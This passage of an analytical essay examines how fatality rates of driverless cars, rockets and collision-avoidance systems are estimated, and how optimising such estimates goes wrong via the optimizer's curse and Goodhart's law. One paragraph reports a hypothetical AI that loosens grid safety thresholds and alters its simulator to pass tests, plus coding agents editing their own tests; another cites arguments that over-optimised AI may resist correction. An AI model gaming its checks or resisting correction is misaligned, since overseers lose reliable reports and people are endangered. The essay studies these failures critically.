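This crash rate covers the planner alone. The simulator gave the software the exact position of every object and the colour of every traffic light, so the rate excludes errors by cameras and other sensors. Including them would probably raise the rate. Sun and colleagues also give no margin of error. They don't break the crashes down by severity either, so calculating expected deaths from the result would require borrowing the number of deaths per crash from data on human drivers.

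The behaviour of the simulated drivers could bias the estimated crash rate in either direction. In one collision from a separate demonstration, a vehicle cut in front of the Autoware car, which braked to a halt and then pulled away so slowly that the vehicle behind ran into it. A real driver might have reacted sooner. If simulated drivers are worse than real ones at reacting to a hesitant car, the estimated rate is too high.

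The result is also weak evidence of how well the method works for safe cars. At one crash every 240 miles, plain simulation would need only about 24,000 miles for a 10 per cent margin of error. For a car as safe as the average human driver, it would need 54 million miles, so accelerating the simulation would matter much more. Mistakes in the traffic model would also matter much more, because the remaining crashes would depend on unusual combinations of events that few recordings contain.

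Sun and colleagues present TeraSim as a way to uncover *unknown* unsafe events. It can do this by combining familiar events in ways nobody had thought to test, as the slow restart shows. But a simulated car can lose a wheel only if someone has included that possibility.

### Checking the simulator against the road

Zhao and colleagues separate the error in a simulated failure rate into sampling error, which shrinks with more runs, and the simulator's bias, which stays the same until someone improves the simulator. Comparing simulated results with road data adds the sampling error of the road data.

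They illustrate how to check a simulator against the road, using invented figures for near misses. On the road, 17 of 500 situations end in a near miss, a rate of 3.4 per cent. In the simulator, 45 of 2,000 do, or 2.25 per cent. They require 95 per cent confidence that the two rates differ by no more than two percentage points. The simulator fails because the confidence is only 83 per cent. More runs raise it to 91 per cent, which is still too low. After a change to the simulator, 58 of 2,000 situations end in a near miss, or 2.9 per cent, and it passes. They then run 50,000 situations and obtain a rate of 2.83 per cent, with a 95 per cent range of about 2.7 to 3.0.

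That narrow range applies only to the rate in the simulator. The 500 real situations are consistent with a true rate on the road of anywhere from about 1.8 to 5.0 per cent. The check also allows repeated attempts against the same 500 situations, so a developer could adjust the simulator until it fits them without making it more accurate elsewhere.

This check barely tests whether a simulator predicts deaths correctly. Five hundred ordinary situations will almost certainly include no deaths, so a simulator in which nobody ever dies would match their death count perfectly. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that small samples usually contain no rare failures, and say that trust in a simulator must also come from the quality of its physics and development. They add that developers can tolerate a simulated failure that would never happen on the road, but a real hazard missing from the simulator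 could be catastrophic.

### Multiplying along a chain of events

Engineering analysis divides a death into steps and estimates each one separately. Werling and colleagues use

*λ*injury = *λ*scenario · *p*behaviour · *p*collision · *p*injury,

where *λ*scenario is how often a dangerous situation arises per hour, and each *p* is the probability of the next step given the ones before it. Suppose a slower car cuts in once every 50 hours. The automated car reacts too late 1 time in 10,000, a late reaction leads to a collision 1 time in 5, and 1 collision in 100 is fatal. The expected rate is then 0.02 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.2 × 0.01 = 4 × 10⁻⁹ fatal crashes per hour.

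A fleet would have to drive for billions of hours to measure that rate directly. The rarest factor in the chain is 1 in 10,000, which engineers can measure on a test track. They can get the rate of cut-ins from recordings from customers' cars, and the chance of death from accident statistics.

An analyst can't estimate the factors from separate averages if one cause affects several of them. For example, rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and lengthens the braking distance. An analyst who treats the two as independent will underestimate how often late detection coincides with a long braking distance.

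*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) accounts for some of these connections by modeling a car as moving between eight states, defined by whether it is at an intersection or between intersections, fast or slow, and braking for a hazard or not. The chance of an accident depends on the current state, and recordings of human drivers are used to estimate how often cars move between states. However, an accident can begin in the model only when the situation calls for braking. The model therefore leaves out accidents in which a car drifts out of its lane on an empty road, or brakes for nothing and is hit from behind.

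### Limits on rocket launches

US law relies on this kind of calculation for rocket launches and re-entries. Part 450 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations limits expected *casualties*, which include serious injuries as well as deaths. This makes the limit stricter than the same numerical limit on expected deaths, and converting it into expected fatalities requires knowing what share of casualties die.

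For falling debris, the basic calculation is

*E*(*C*) = Σ *P* · *A* · *D*,

where *P* is the probability of a failure that drops debris on a particular region, *A* is the casualty area (the total area of ground in which the fragments would kill or seriously injure a person) and *D* is the number of people per unit of area. The sum runs over kinds of failure and regions. A full analysis also has to consider when in the flight the rocket fails, the wind and whether people are indoors.

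Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that a rocket breaks up over 1,000 square kilometres of farmland where 10,000 people live. The break-up scatters 50 fragments, each with a casualty area of 10 square metres, for a total of 500 square metres. The population density is 10⁻⁵ people per square metre, so a break-up causes 0.005 expected casualties. Multiplying by the 2 per cent chance gives 10⁻⁴ expected casualties per launch, which equals the limit for the general public.

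The table compares the farmland launch and two other invented launches with the collective limit, the individual limit and the threshold for severe outcomes in eCFR. In one of the other two, a failure has a 10 per cent probability and would expose each of the five people in a single farmhouse to a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming a casualty. In the other, a failure has a probability of 1 in 10 million and would send the rocket into a city of a million people, injuring or killing 500.

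| Launch | Expected casualties (limit 10⁻⁴) | Highest individual risk (limit 10⁻⁶) | Expected casualties if the failure happens (threshold 10⁻³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmland | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | 0.005 |
| Farmhouse | 0.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | 0.0005 |
| City | 0.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 500 |

All three launches satisfy the collective limit. The farmhouse launch exceeds the individual limit by a factor of ten because its few expected deaths are concentrated among a few people. The city launch resembles System B, since its low number of expected deaths comes from a very unlikely disaster.

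The conditional figure in the last column leaves out *P*, the probability of failure, which is especially uncertain for a new rocket. A company could meet the collective limit by claiming that its rocket is extremely reliable, but the claim would not change the conditional figure. The farmland launch is over the threshold, so its operator would need an abort system or demonstrated reliability even though the launch meets the collective limit. If the conditional figure is above 0.01, the requirements for the abort system are stricter.

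The collective total also depends on which people and hazards it includes. A 2016 rule from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, required operators to add together the risks from three hazards, which the present rules list as debris, toxic release and distant blast effects. The total excludes people in aircraft, who are covered by a separate limit on the probability of a debris strike, and workers at neighbouring launch sites, who have their own limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴. Launch and re-entry also have separate limits of 10⁻⁴ each, so an orbital mission that later returns to Earth can use that limit twice.

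The FAA explained when it adopted Part 450 that the rules replaced many detailed instructions with performance targets and gave companies more freedom in how to meet them. That freedom suits new designs, but it also lets an applicant choose among methods of calculation. The rules require accurate data and statistically valid analysis. After each flight, the operator must compare what happened with the assumptions in the analysis and resolve any inconsistencies before flying again.

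### The European figure

The launch limits are binding, but the European Union's figure of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour, in Regulation 2022/1426, is only indicative. At that rate, a driverless vehicle would reach the launch limit of 10⁻⁴ expected deaths after 1,000 hours.

Demonstrating the European figure with 95 per cent confidence by driving alone would take about 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles that each run 3,000 hours a year would need nearly seven years, so manufacturers who want approval sooner have to calculate the death rate. Estimating it to within 10 per cent by plain simulation would take a billion simulated hours.

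One can derive similar figures from ordinary mortality. Werling and colleagues mention a rule called minimum endogenous mortality, which starts from the death rate of the healthiest age group, about 2 × 10⁻⁴ a year. The rule allows a new technology to add a twentieth of that rate. For someone who spends 400 hours a year in a vehicle, the allowed increase is 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour of travel, a quarter of the European figure.

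A fixed rate can also be too lenient where people already drive safely. In Werling and colleagues' illustrative statistics for motorway traffic jams, human drivers cause 10 deaths per billion hours, or 10⁻⁸ per hour. A system that just met the European figure would cause deaths at ten times that rate, and only the regulation's separate comparison with manual driving would rule it out. BMW instead aims for a positive risk balance, meaning a lower rate than human drivers for each of light injuries, severe injuries and deaths, with an additional safety factor.

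### The United Nations regulation

The UN's new rules on automated driving put less weight on numbers. Its vehicle standards forum, WP.29, voted for them on 24 June 2026, and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) called them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. The rules consist of two texts, one for each international agreement under which countries coordinate vehicle rules.

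The text under the 1958 agreement, draft UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object, but not in countries that have objected or chosen to wait.

Manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). That wording is closer to the tests courts apply to a driver's conduct than to a limit on expected deaths. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, a documented safety case and monitoring after release than on strict pass-or-fail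 tests. The companion text requires simulation, track tests and real driving (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026).

Without a numerical pass mark, a company has less reason to manipulate any particular estimate. But outsiders will find it harder to tell whether two authorities apply the same standard, since one may take "unreasonable" to mean 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour and another 10⁻⁸. Much will depend on the guidance about what evidence to accept. A version of that guidance was still in draft after a workshop in spring 2026, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) describes a restructuring expected before a meeting in September.

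### What a manufacturer can offer as evidence

BMW's framework describes in detail how a company can support a claim of a very low rate. The engineers list the dangerous situations, give each a share of the permitted risk, and design the car so that no single sensor error causes a crash. They then measure the errors of each part, simulate how the errors combine, and add up the results.

Redundancy is what makes the amount of testing manageable. In one example, a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors (a camera, a radar and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light) detect the person. In 1,000 test encounters the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. Zero misses don't prove a perfect sensor, so Werling and colleagues estimate each probability as (*failures* + 1) / (*trials* + 2), which gives 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the sensors fail independently, the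 probability that at least two miss the same pedestrian is

*p* = *p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₁*p*₃ + *p*₂*p*₃ − 2*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

Reaching the same estimate by testing the car as a whole would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure, a hundred times as many.

Nearly all of that saving comes from assuming independence. Suppose low sun and spray blind all three sensors in 1 encounter in 10,000. The car would then miss about 11 pedestrians in 100,000 instead of one, and there is a 90 per cent chance that 1,000 trials would include no such encounter. To show with 95 per cent confidence that shared failures are rarer than 1 in 100,000, engineers would need about 300,000 encounters without a shared failure, more than in the whole-car test that the calculation replaces. Werling and colleagues argue that using different types of sensor and training their software on separate data makes independence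 more plausible, but they admit that the remaining dependence is difficult to estimate from rare failures.

The calculated risk excludes software bugs. Werling and colleagues say that no statistical method for validating software reliability is broadly accepted, so BMW deals with bugs through the development procedures of ISO 26262. Those procedures may well work, but the estimate still leaves out faults that a bad update could put into every car. Werling and colleagues also say that no known method can guarantee a complete list of dangerous situations. By the earlier formula for model error, even a small chance of a serious omission can outweigh the calculated rate.

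BMW's calculation also excludes collisions that other road users cause and the system can't prevent. As with Waymo's record, the comparison is fair only if the human benchmark excludes the same kind of collision. Werling and colleagues take the benchmark in their example from public accident statistics and don't describe a matching exclusion.

The calculation is most useful for improving a design. In the blocked-lane example, the situation arises once every 50 hours, so the simulated injury probability of 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ becomes 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ severe injuries per hour. The human benchmark for all situations together is 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, so this situation alone produces about seven times that rate. In the simulation, most of the risk comes from high speed. Lowering the top speed everywhere would make the system less useful, so the engineers limit how much faster the car may go than traffic in the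 next lane. They choose a limit that keeps the total risk within the budget.

Werling and colleagues recommend finding the cautious assumptions that add most to the calculated risk and replacing them with more realistic ones. This is sensible, but repeating it until the total meets the target can bias the estimate, because the team then scrutinises assumptions that make the risk look too high more than those that make it look too low. If the team stops as soon as it meets the target, the remaining errors will tend to understate the risk. Werling and colleagues also advise keeping the validation data away from the developers, which helps with the data but not with the choice of assumptions. An outside reviewer could search specifically for optimistic assumptions.

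Customers' cars can later supply some of the missing evidence. If each car meets the relevant situation once every 50 hours, 1,500 cars running 3,000 hours a year will record 90,000 encounters annually, so collecting the 300,000 needed to test for shared sensor failures will take a little over three years. Errors by individual sensors are much more common, so a serious mistake in their predicted rates should show up within weeks. BMW monitors its cars, and Werling and colleagues report that all parameters are within expected norms, but they give no figures. Publishing the predicted and observed error rates side by side would let outsiders test the calculation long before there were enough deaths to estimate a fatality rate.

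## Theory: why optimising an estimate of deaths can fail to save lives

A company that compares several versions of its software and releases the one with the lowest estimated death rate has probably underestimated that version's death rate. This happens even if every estimate is honest and correct on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect for any decision in which someone picks the best-looking of several uncertain options.

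### The lowest of ten estimates

Suppose ten releases all have a true rate of 1.0 deaths per 100 million miles, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation *s* = 0.2. The lowest of the ten estimates is nearly always too low, and on average it lies 1.54 *s* below the true rate, at 0.69. A company that chooses the release with the lowest estimate therefore expects to prevent almost a third of the deaths, but it prevents none because all ten releases have the same true rate.

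The gap widens with the number of options. It averages 0.85 *s* for three options and about 2 *s* for 30, the latter figure coming from a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. For a million options it is about 4.9 *s*, so the lowest estimate among a million identical designs would be only 0.03 deaths per 100 million miles. *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in Arbital's online reference on AI alignment, points out that this can happen even if a program doesn't list its options. A program that improves a design step by step is still searching a large space, and it will tend to move towards designs whose death rates it underestimates.

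Real differences between the options reduce the problem. Smith and Winkler simulated a choice among three options whose true values were equally spaced. With a spacing of one standard deviation of the error, the best option won 73 per cent of the time and the winner's estimate was too optimistic by 0.54 standard deviations. With a spacing of three, those figures were 98 per cent and 0.07. (The original article gave 0.22 instead of 0.54. A reader alerted them to a mistake in the simulation, and Smith and Winkler published a correction in 2007.)

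Options that have had little testing are especially likely to get the highest estimate by luck. In Arbital's example, five actions each gain $10, and their estimates have an error of $2. Five others each lose $20, and their estimates have an error of $100. One of the losing actions gets the highest estimate about nine times in ten.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards the average, which statisticians call shrinkage. If *x* is the estimate for one release, *m* the average true rate across releases and τ the standard deviation of the true rates, the corrected estimate is

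*m* + *w* · (*x* − *m*), where *w* = τ² / (τ² + *s*²).

If the releases are identical, τ is zero and every corrected estimate equals *m*. If τ is 0.1, *w* is 0.2. The lowest of ten estimates then averages about 0.66, and shrinkage corrects it to 0.93, which is also the average true rate of the chosen release. Choosing the lowest estimate therefore reduces the true rate by 0.07 on average, rather than by the 0.34 implied by the uncorrected estimate.

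Shrinkage can also change which release has the lowest estimate. Suppose a well-tested release has an estimate of 0.80 with an error of 0.05, and a barely tested one has 0.70 with an error of 0.3. With *m* at 1.0 and τ at 0.1, the corrected figures are 0.84 and 0.97, so the company should pick the well-tested release.

Choosing *m* and τ is difficult, as several readers of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected. A hierarchical model estimates both from the releases. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), Smith and Winkler used this approach, as did another article a year later. But ten releases give only a rough value for τ, and Arbital warns that a wide enough search will exploit flaws in the prior too.

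The simpler remedy is to test the chosen release again on new data. The error in the new estimate didn't influence the company's choice, so the new estimate is correct on average. But if the company responds to a disappointing result by testing the runner-up, and continues until a release passes, it is again favouring releases whose estimates are too low by chance.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

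Random error is only one reason a measure can stop tracking deaths once people optimise it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms.

The *regressional* form is a general version of the optimiser's curse. Anyone who selects on a measure that equals the goal plus noise also selects for the noise. Suppose a company sends more cars to the districts where its cars had the lowest injury-crash rates last year. Some of those districts are safer but others were lucky, so the rates there will probably rise. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this form unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is also fairly mild, because the districts with the best records are still the best guess at which are safest.

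In the *extremal* form, optimisation pushes the measure outside the range where anyone has checked it. Suppose that on a motorway where people drive at 55 to 75 miles an hour, the slower cars have fewer fatal crashes. A planner that relies on a straight line fitted to those data will choose the lowest speed available, perhaps 15 miles an hour, and lorries will run into the slow cars from behind. The straight line is too simple a model for speeds that low. The relationship between a measure and what it tracks can also change abruptly at some boundary, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than its design allows.

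The *causal* form arises when someone changes the measure without changing what causes the deaths. Hard braking and fatal crashes tend to occur together because both can result from detecting a hazard too late. If engineers make the brakes gentler, the count of hard braking falls, but the car detects hazards no sooner and now takes longer to stop. Likewise, setting an airbag to open only in more violent crashes reduces the number of crashes in which airbags open without making anyone safer.

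Acting on a shared cause can save lives and still weaken the measure. If rain causes both bumps and deaths, a company that stops driving in the rain will reduce both. But the remaining bumps have other causes and may be a worse guide to the remaining deaths.

In the *adversarial* form, someone with different goals exploits the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant recall the story, possibly a legend, that British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed cobras. A regulator who gave a driverless fleet credit for every near miss it avoided might get cars that drove too close and then braked. An adversary can also act before the regulator chooses a design. A supplier that earns most from cheap sensors could submit only the cheap designs that happen to do well in the regulator's simulator. Each submitted result would be accurate, but the regulator's choice would mainly serve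 the supplier's profits.

### Deaths, miles and simulators

A fatality rate can be gamed through the deaths it counts, the miles it divides by or the method that estimates it.

The numerator can fall without fewer people dying. Suppose a fleet's operator counts only deaths that occur while the software is in control. If a car hands control to its passenger one second before an unavoidable fatal crash, the death is not counted. If this happens in four of ten fatal crashes, the official figure falls by 40 per cent although the same people die. Counting every death within half a minute of a handover would close this gap, but whoever defines the measure has to anticipate the problem.

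*The denominator.* In the next example, a company's cars become more dangerous on hard roads, such as unlit country roads, but drive billions more miles on easy ones.

| | Hard roads | Easy roads | All roads | Deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10 deaths in 500 million miles | 1 death in 500 million miles | 11 deaths in 1 billion miles | 1.10 |
| Year 2 | 15 deaths in 500 million miles | 9 deaths in 4.5 billion miles | 24 deaths in 5 billion miles | 0.48 |

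The overall rate falls by 56 per cent, although deaths on hard roads rise by half and total deaths more than double. If the mix of roads had stayed the same as in the first year, the second year's rate would have been 1.6.

Weighting the human benchmark by where the fleet drives, as Waymo does, removes the apparent improvement but can still hide the danger. Suppose human drivers cause 2.5 deaths per 100 million miles on the hard roads and 0.4 on the easy ones. The weighted benchmark is then 1.45 in the first year and 0.61 in the second, so the fleet appears 24 per cent safer than human drivers in the first year and 21 per cent safer in the second. On the hard roads alone, it goes from 20 per cent safer than human drivers to 20 per cent more dangerous.

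The 4 billion extra easy miles may still be worth driving. If they replaced human driving, they prevented 16 deaths and caused 8. But if the cars drove around empty to improve the statistics, they caused 8 deaths and prevented none. A regulator therefore needs separate rates for each type of road and a count of the miles that carried someone.

*The estimator.* Suppose every pedestrian in a simulator steps back when a car approaches. One design brakes for pedestrians and causes three deaths a year on real roads, one of a pedestrian and two in rear-end collisions. The simulator predicts only the two rear-end deaths. A second design hardly brakes for pedestrians. It kills 20 of them a year but causes no rear-end deaths, so the simulator predicts zero deaths. An engineer who had never used this simulator would be unlikely to propose the second design, but an optimiser that uses the simulator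 to compare thousands of designs will probably choose one like it, because no design can have fewer predicted deaths.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) describe a hypothetical AI system that combines several of these tricks. The system maintains the software of an electricity grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so it loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. There are fewer outages, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. Marklund and colleagues compare this with reports of coding agents that changed the tests of their own code. They note that designers can usually fix a loophole once they find it, but that there are too many to list in advance.

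### When further optimisation does harm

Whether strong optimisation stops helping or starts to do harm depends largely on how common very large errors are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study what happens to the goal among the options that score highest on a measure equal to the goal plus an independent error.

Suppose each of many car designs would save between 0 and 100 lives a year, with every value equally likely, and each estimate exceeds the true savings by a random amount drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of 10. Designs with an estimate of 110 then save 90 lives a year on average, and so do designs with an estimate of 200. Above 100, a higher estimate gives no further information about the true savings, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang call *weak* Goodhart.

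If the errors follow a power law with the same average and a tail index of 2, then among the designs with the highest estimates, those with higher estimates save fewer lives on average. Designs with an estimate of 110 save an average of 86 lives, those with an estimate of 200 save 66, and those with an estimate of 1,000 save 53, hardly more than a design picked at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this inverse relationship *strong* Goodhart.

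They also give a rough limit on how selective one can safely be when large errors are common. If ρ is the correlation between measure and goal over all the options, one should not keep a smaller share of them than

√(1/ρ² − 1).

With a correlation of 0.9, this means keeping about half the options. With 0.99, it means keeping the top 14 per cent, and selecting the top 1 per cent requires a correlation of 0.99995. But if the errors are normally distributed, a measure with a correlation of 0.99 remains informative until one selects roughly the best option in 50 billion.

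With normal errors the goal can keep improving even when the correlation fades. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, prove this for goals and errors that may depend on each other, provided the goal varies more than the error. If *a* is the variance of the goal, *b* that of the error and *c* their covariance, the share of an extreme measured gain that is real approaches

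(*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*).

With *a* = 4, *b* = 1 and *c* = 0, that is 80 per cent. They call this case *benign*. They also construct a case with heavy-tailed errors in which the goal collapses faster when the tail is lighter. We therefore can't tell from the thickness of the tail alone how quickly the harm sets in.

An estimate that a design saves 1,000 lives a year is obviously wrong if only 100 people die, but an estimate near zero deaths looks plausible even for a design with an unrecognised risk of a disaster like System B's. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's similar worst case, the error has its thickest tail where the goal is worst. Selecting the highest measured values can then make the expected goal fall without limit, even though the error averages zero for every value of the goal. Deaths can't rise without limit, but a large fleet could still cause very many.

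### Can anyone locate the breaking point?

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, conclude from such results that developers should limit how strongly they optimise general-purpose AI. Training never satisfies its objective exactly, because data, computing power and the model's capacity are finite. The objective itself only approximates what the developers want. Nobody can express what they want as a formula, so nobody can know how the errors are distributed or when further optimisation becomes harmful. Maier and colleagues regard the strong form of Goodhart's law as a plausible default and expect systems that reach it to resist correction, leading to a loss of human control. They propose stopping optimisation early, with a safety margin, or restricting the model's capacity.

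The argument is weaker when the goal is to reduce deaths, because people can define and eventually count deaths. For System A, with its ten separate deaths a year, the authorities would notice within a few years that a new design was doing harm. They would find the breaking point only after passing it, and some people would die as a result. For System B, Maier and colleagues' argument applies almost in full.

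Experiments give only limited support to the claim that strong Goodhart is the default. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) optimised imperfect reward functions in small artificial worlds, such as grids with a goal and a cliff. The true reward rose and then fell in only 19.3 per cent of the experiments. That percentage depends on how they generated the worlds and reward functions, so we can't use it to estimate how often the same would happen with cars.

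"Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning" explains geometrically why the true reward can fall as training raises the measured reward. All the possible ways of behaving form a solid with flat faces, and training moves through it in the direction that raises the measured reward fastest. At first this usually raises the true reward too. When the path reaches a face, it has to turn and continue along it, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

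Their analysis yields a rule for limiting optimisation. Let θ be the largest plausible angle between the measured and the true reward, where zero means that both rank all behaviour identically. Training should stop when the measured reward rises, per unit of change in behaviour, at less than sin(θ) times its steepest possible rate. If θ is 30 degrees, the threshold is half the steepest possible rate. The rule prevented the fall in every experiment. It also partly answers Maier and colleagues, because developers who can put an upper limit on the error don't need to know where the breaking point is. But if the true angle exceeds their limit, the outcome can be as bad as without the rule.

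Marklund and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from theory. Under their assumptions, a very capable system with a fixed, outcome-based objective causes a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. A less capable system can do better than no system at all, which they call Goldilocks' Law. They prove that a suitable level of optimisation exists for some imperfect objective, but don't show how to find it. Their main theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about any other. This assumption fits road deaths poorly, because a system that has learned it is bad to hit one pedestrian can apply this to the next. A second version of the theorem allows for groups of similar outcomes.

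Another reply is to keep some measures out of the optimisation and stop when they no longer improve. This works less well the more their errors correlate with those of the optimised measure. Take the ten identical releases again, and suppose a second simulator shares half of the first one's error variance, perhaps because both use the same model of pedestrians. The winner's estimated rate averages 0.69 in the first simulator and 0.85 in the second, while its true rate is 1.0. The second simulator reveals only half of the error, and an engineer might easily take 0.85 as confirmation that the release is an improvement.

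In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, Manheim thinks that people can deal with the regressional and extremal forms of Goodhart's law by limiting optimisation, continually revising the measures, and requiring outside checks before a system enters unfamiliar conditions. He is less hopeful about causal mistakes, because they tend to appear only when a system acts in the full complexity of the real world, and a reviewer who shares the system's mistaken causal beliefs will approve the same bad plan.

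Causal knowledge can also help identify measures that stay aligned with deaths when optimised. If a car's software brakes earlier, so that all its remaining collisions happen at lower speeds, fewer people will die, because impact speed contributes to deaths. Optimising for lower impact speed is fairly safe so long as the car doesn't cause new collisions. A count of hard braking has no such direct link to deaths.

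Limiting optimisation can mean saving fewer lives. Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. Suppose that full optimisation of a fleet's software would save 100 lives a year if the estimates were sound but cause 1,000 extra deaths if they were not, while stopping early would save 75 either way. Full optimisation would then save more lives on average only if the chance that the estimates were sound exceeded about 97.7 per cent.

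## Experiments with planners and learning agents that optimise a harm score

Aviation authorities have already accepted a system, ACAS X, that works by minimising an estimate of harm. It tells airline pilots to climb, descend or level off when another aircraft comes too close. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes such systems as the last layer of protection after flight planning and air traffic control, most active in the final minute before a possible collision. The older system, TCAS, follows hand-written rules. It projects both aircraft along straight lines and, if they would pass too close, picks the gentlest manoeuvre that gives enough separation. ACAS X replaces those rules with a table of expected costs and chooses the action with the lowest expected cost.

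### Working backwards from a collision

The table describes an encounter by a few numbers, such as the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time until they meet horizontally and the last instruction to the pilot. In its simplest form, the cost of an encounter is

cost = *C* + *λA*,

where *C* is 1 if the aircraft nearly collide and 0 otherwise, *A* is 1 if the pilot receives an alert and 0 otherwise, and *λ* is the price of an alert. If alerts cost nothing, the system would have no reason not to send pilots away from every aircraft in the area.

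Dynamic programming fills in the table. It starts at the moment of possible collision, where the costs are known, and works backwards one step at a time:

*J*ₜ(*s*) = min over *a* of [ *c*(*s*, *a*) + Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · *J*ₜ₋₁(*s*′) ].

Here *J*ₜ(*s*) is the lowest expected cost from situation *s* with *t* steps left, *c*(*s*, *a*) is the immediate cost of action *a*, and the sum averages over the situations *s*′ that might follow.

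A toy version has only a few altitude levels, and a near miss happens if the two aircraft are on the same level when time runs out. Without an instruction, the aircraft stays on its level with probability 0.6 and drifts one level up or down with probability 0.2 each. After an instruction to climb, it rises one level with probability 0.8, rises two with probability 0.1 and stays put with probability 0.1. An instruction to descend has the same probabilities in the opposite direction. The penalty is 1 for a near miss and 0.01 for each step with an instruction.

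1. With one step left and both aircraft on the same level, doing nothing costs 0.6 and climbing costs 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.11.
2. With one step left and the aircraft one level apart, doing nothing costs 0.2 and moving away costs 0.01. Two levels apart, doing nothing costs 0.
3. With two steps left and both on the same level, waiting costs 0.6 × 0.11 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.070. Climbing costs 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.11 = 0.029, so the pilot should climb at once.

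If only the penalty for each instruction changes, to 0.1, the expected total penalty is 0.16 for waiting and 0.20 for climbing at once, so the pilot should wait. The average number of steps with an instruction then falls from 1.9 to 1, but the chance of a near miss rises from 1 to 6 per cent.

The real calculation may have to cover as many as 10 million situations. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) reports that it takes about 10 minutes on a desktop computer and produces a table of about 300 megabytes. In flight, the system consults the table once a second. Because the sensors are imprecise, it averages the costs over the positions where the other aircraft might be.

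Some of the results surprised people who had worked on TCAS for many years. When two aircraft are at almost the same altitude, for instance, it can be best to delay the alert until it is clear which will end up higher. Another result came from a simplified model, which assumed that pilots always take exactly five seconds to respond. Its table never issued an alert in the last five seconds, because under that assumption the alert would come too late to help. Some real pilots react faster, so the actual system's model allows for a wide range of delays.

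### Near misses in place of deaths

Mid-air collisions are too rare for engineers to tune such a system by counting them. Katz and colleagues put the current rate for jet airliners at about one per 650 million flight hours. With roughly 75 million flight hours a year worldwide, that is about one collision every nine years.

ACAS X therefore uses a proxy, the near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. A simulator can then treat the aircraft as points. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one in ten of these events is an actual collision.

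Converting near misses into deaths also requires knowing how many people are on board. If one near miss in ten were a collision that killed everyone, a near miss between two airliners with 150 people each would add 30 expected deaths, and one between an airliner and a two-seater would add about 15. The proxy counts each as one event. A near miss is still a much closer proxy for a death than hard braking is on the road, because two aircraft can't collide without first coming this close.

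The share of near misses that end in a collision could change, however, once a system minimises near misses. If it prevented most of those in which the aircraft would have passed 90 feet apart, but few in which they were heading straight for each other, near misses would fall faster than collisions. Simulating the remaining near misses with the shapes of the aircraft included would show whether this had happened.

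### Nine rounds of tuning

Alerts carry a penalty because pilots stop trusting a system that raises false alarms. In some situations, more than 80 per cent of TCAS alerts come during normal, safe procedures. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes how the developers adjusted the penalties over fifteen months and nine versions of the table.

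The first version was already much safer than TCAS in simulation, but it behaved in ways that no pilot would accept. It reversed its instructions nearly five times as often as TCAS and told pilots to cross the other aircraft's altitude 54 per cent more often. In one simulated encounter with repeated reversals, it switched between climb and descend instructions ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The first three versions issued fewer alerts overall but more of the disruptive kind, which require a climb or descent.

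The developers raised the penalty for a reversal and made it infinite for a second one. They also added a penalty that grew with the difference between the instructed and current vertical speeds, which favoured gentler instructions. In the ninth version, reversals were about two thirds less frequent than with TCAS, altitude crossings 53 per cent less frequent and disruptive alerts 28 per cent less frequent. However, the system strengthened an earlier instruction 6 per cent more often, because it now tended to start with a mild one.

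The developers found these problems because they measured reversals, crossings and alerts separately and reviewed hundreds of encounters. They would not have found them from the total cost, since each version had the lowest expected cost under its own penalties.

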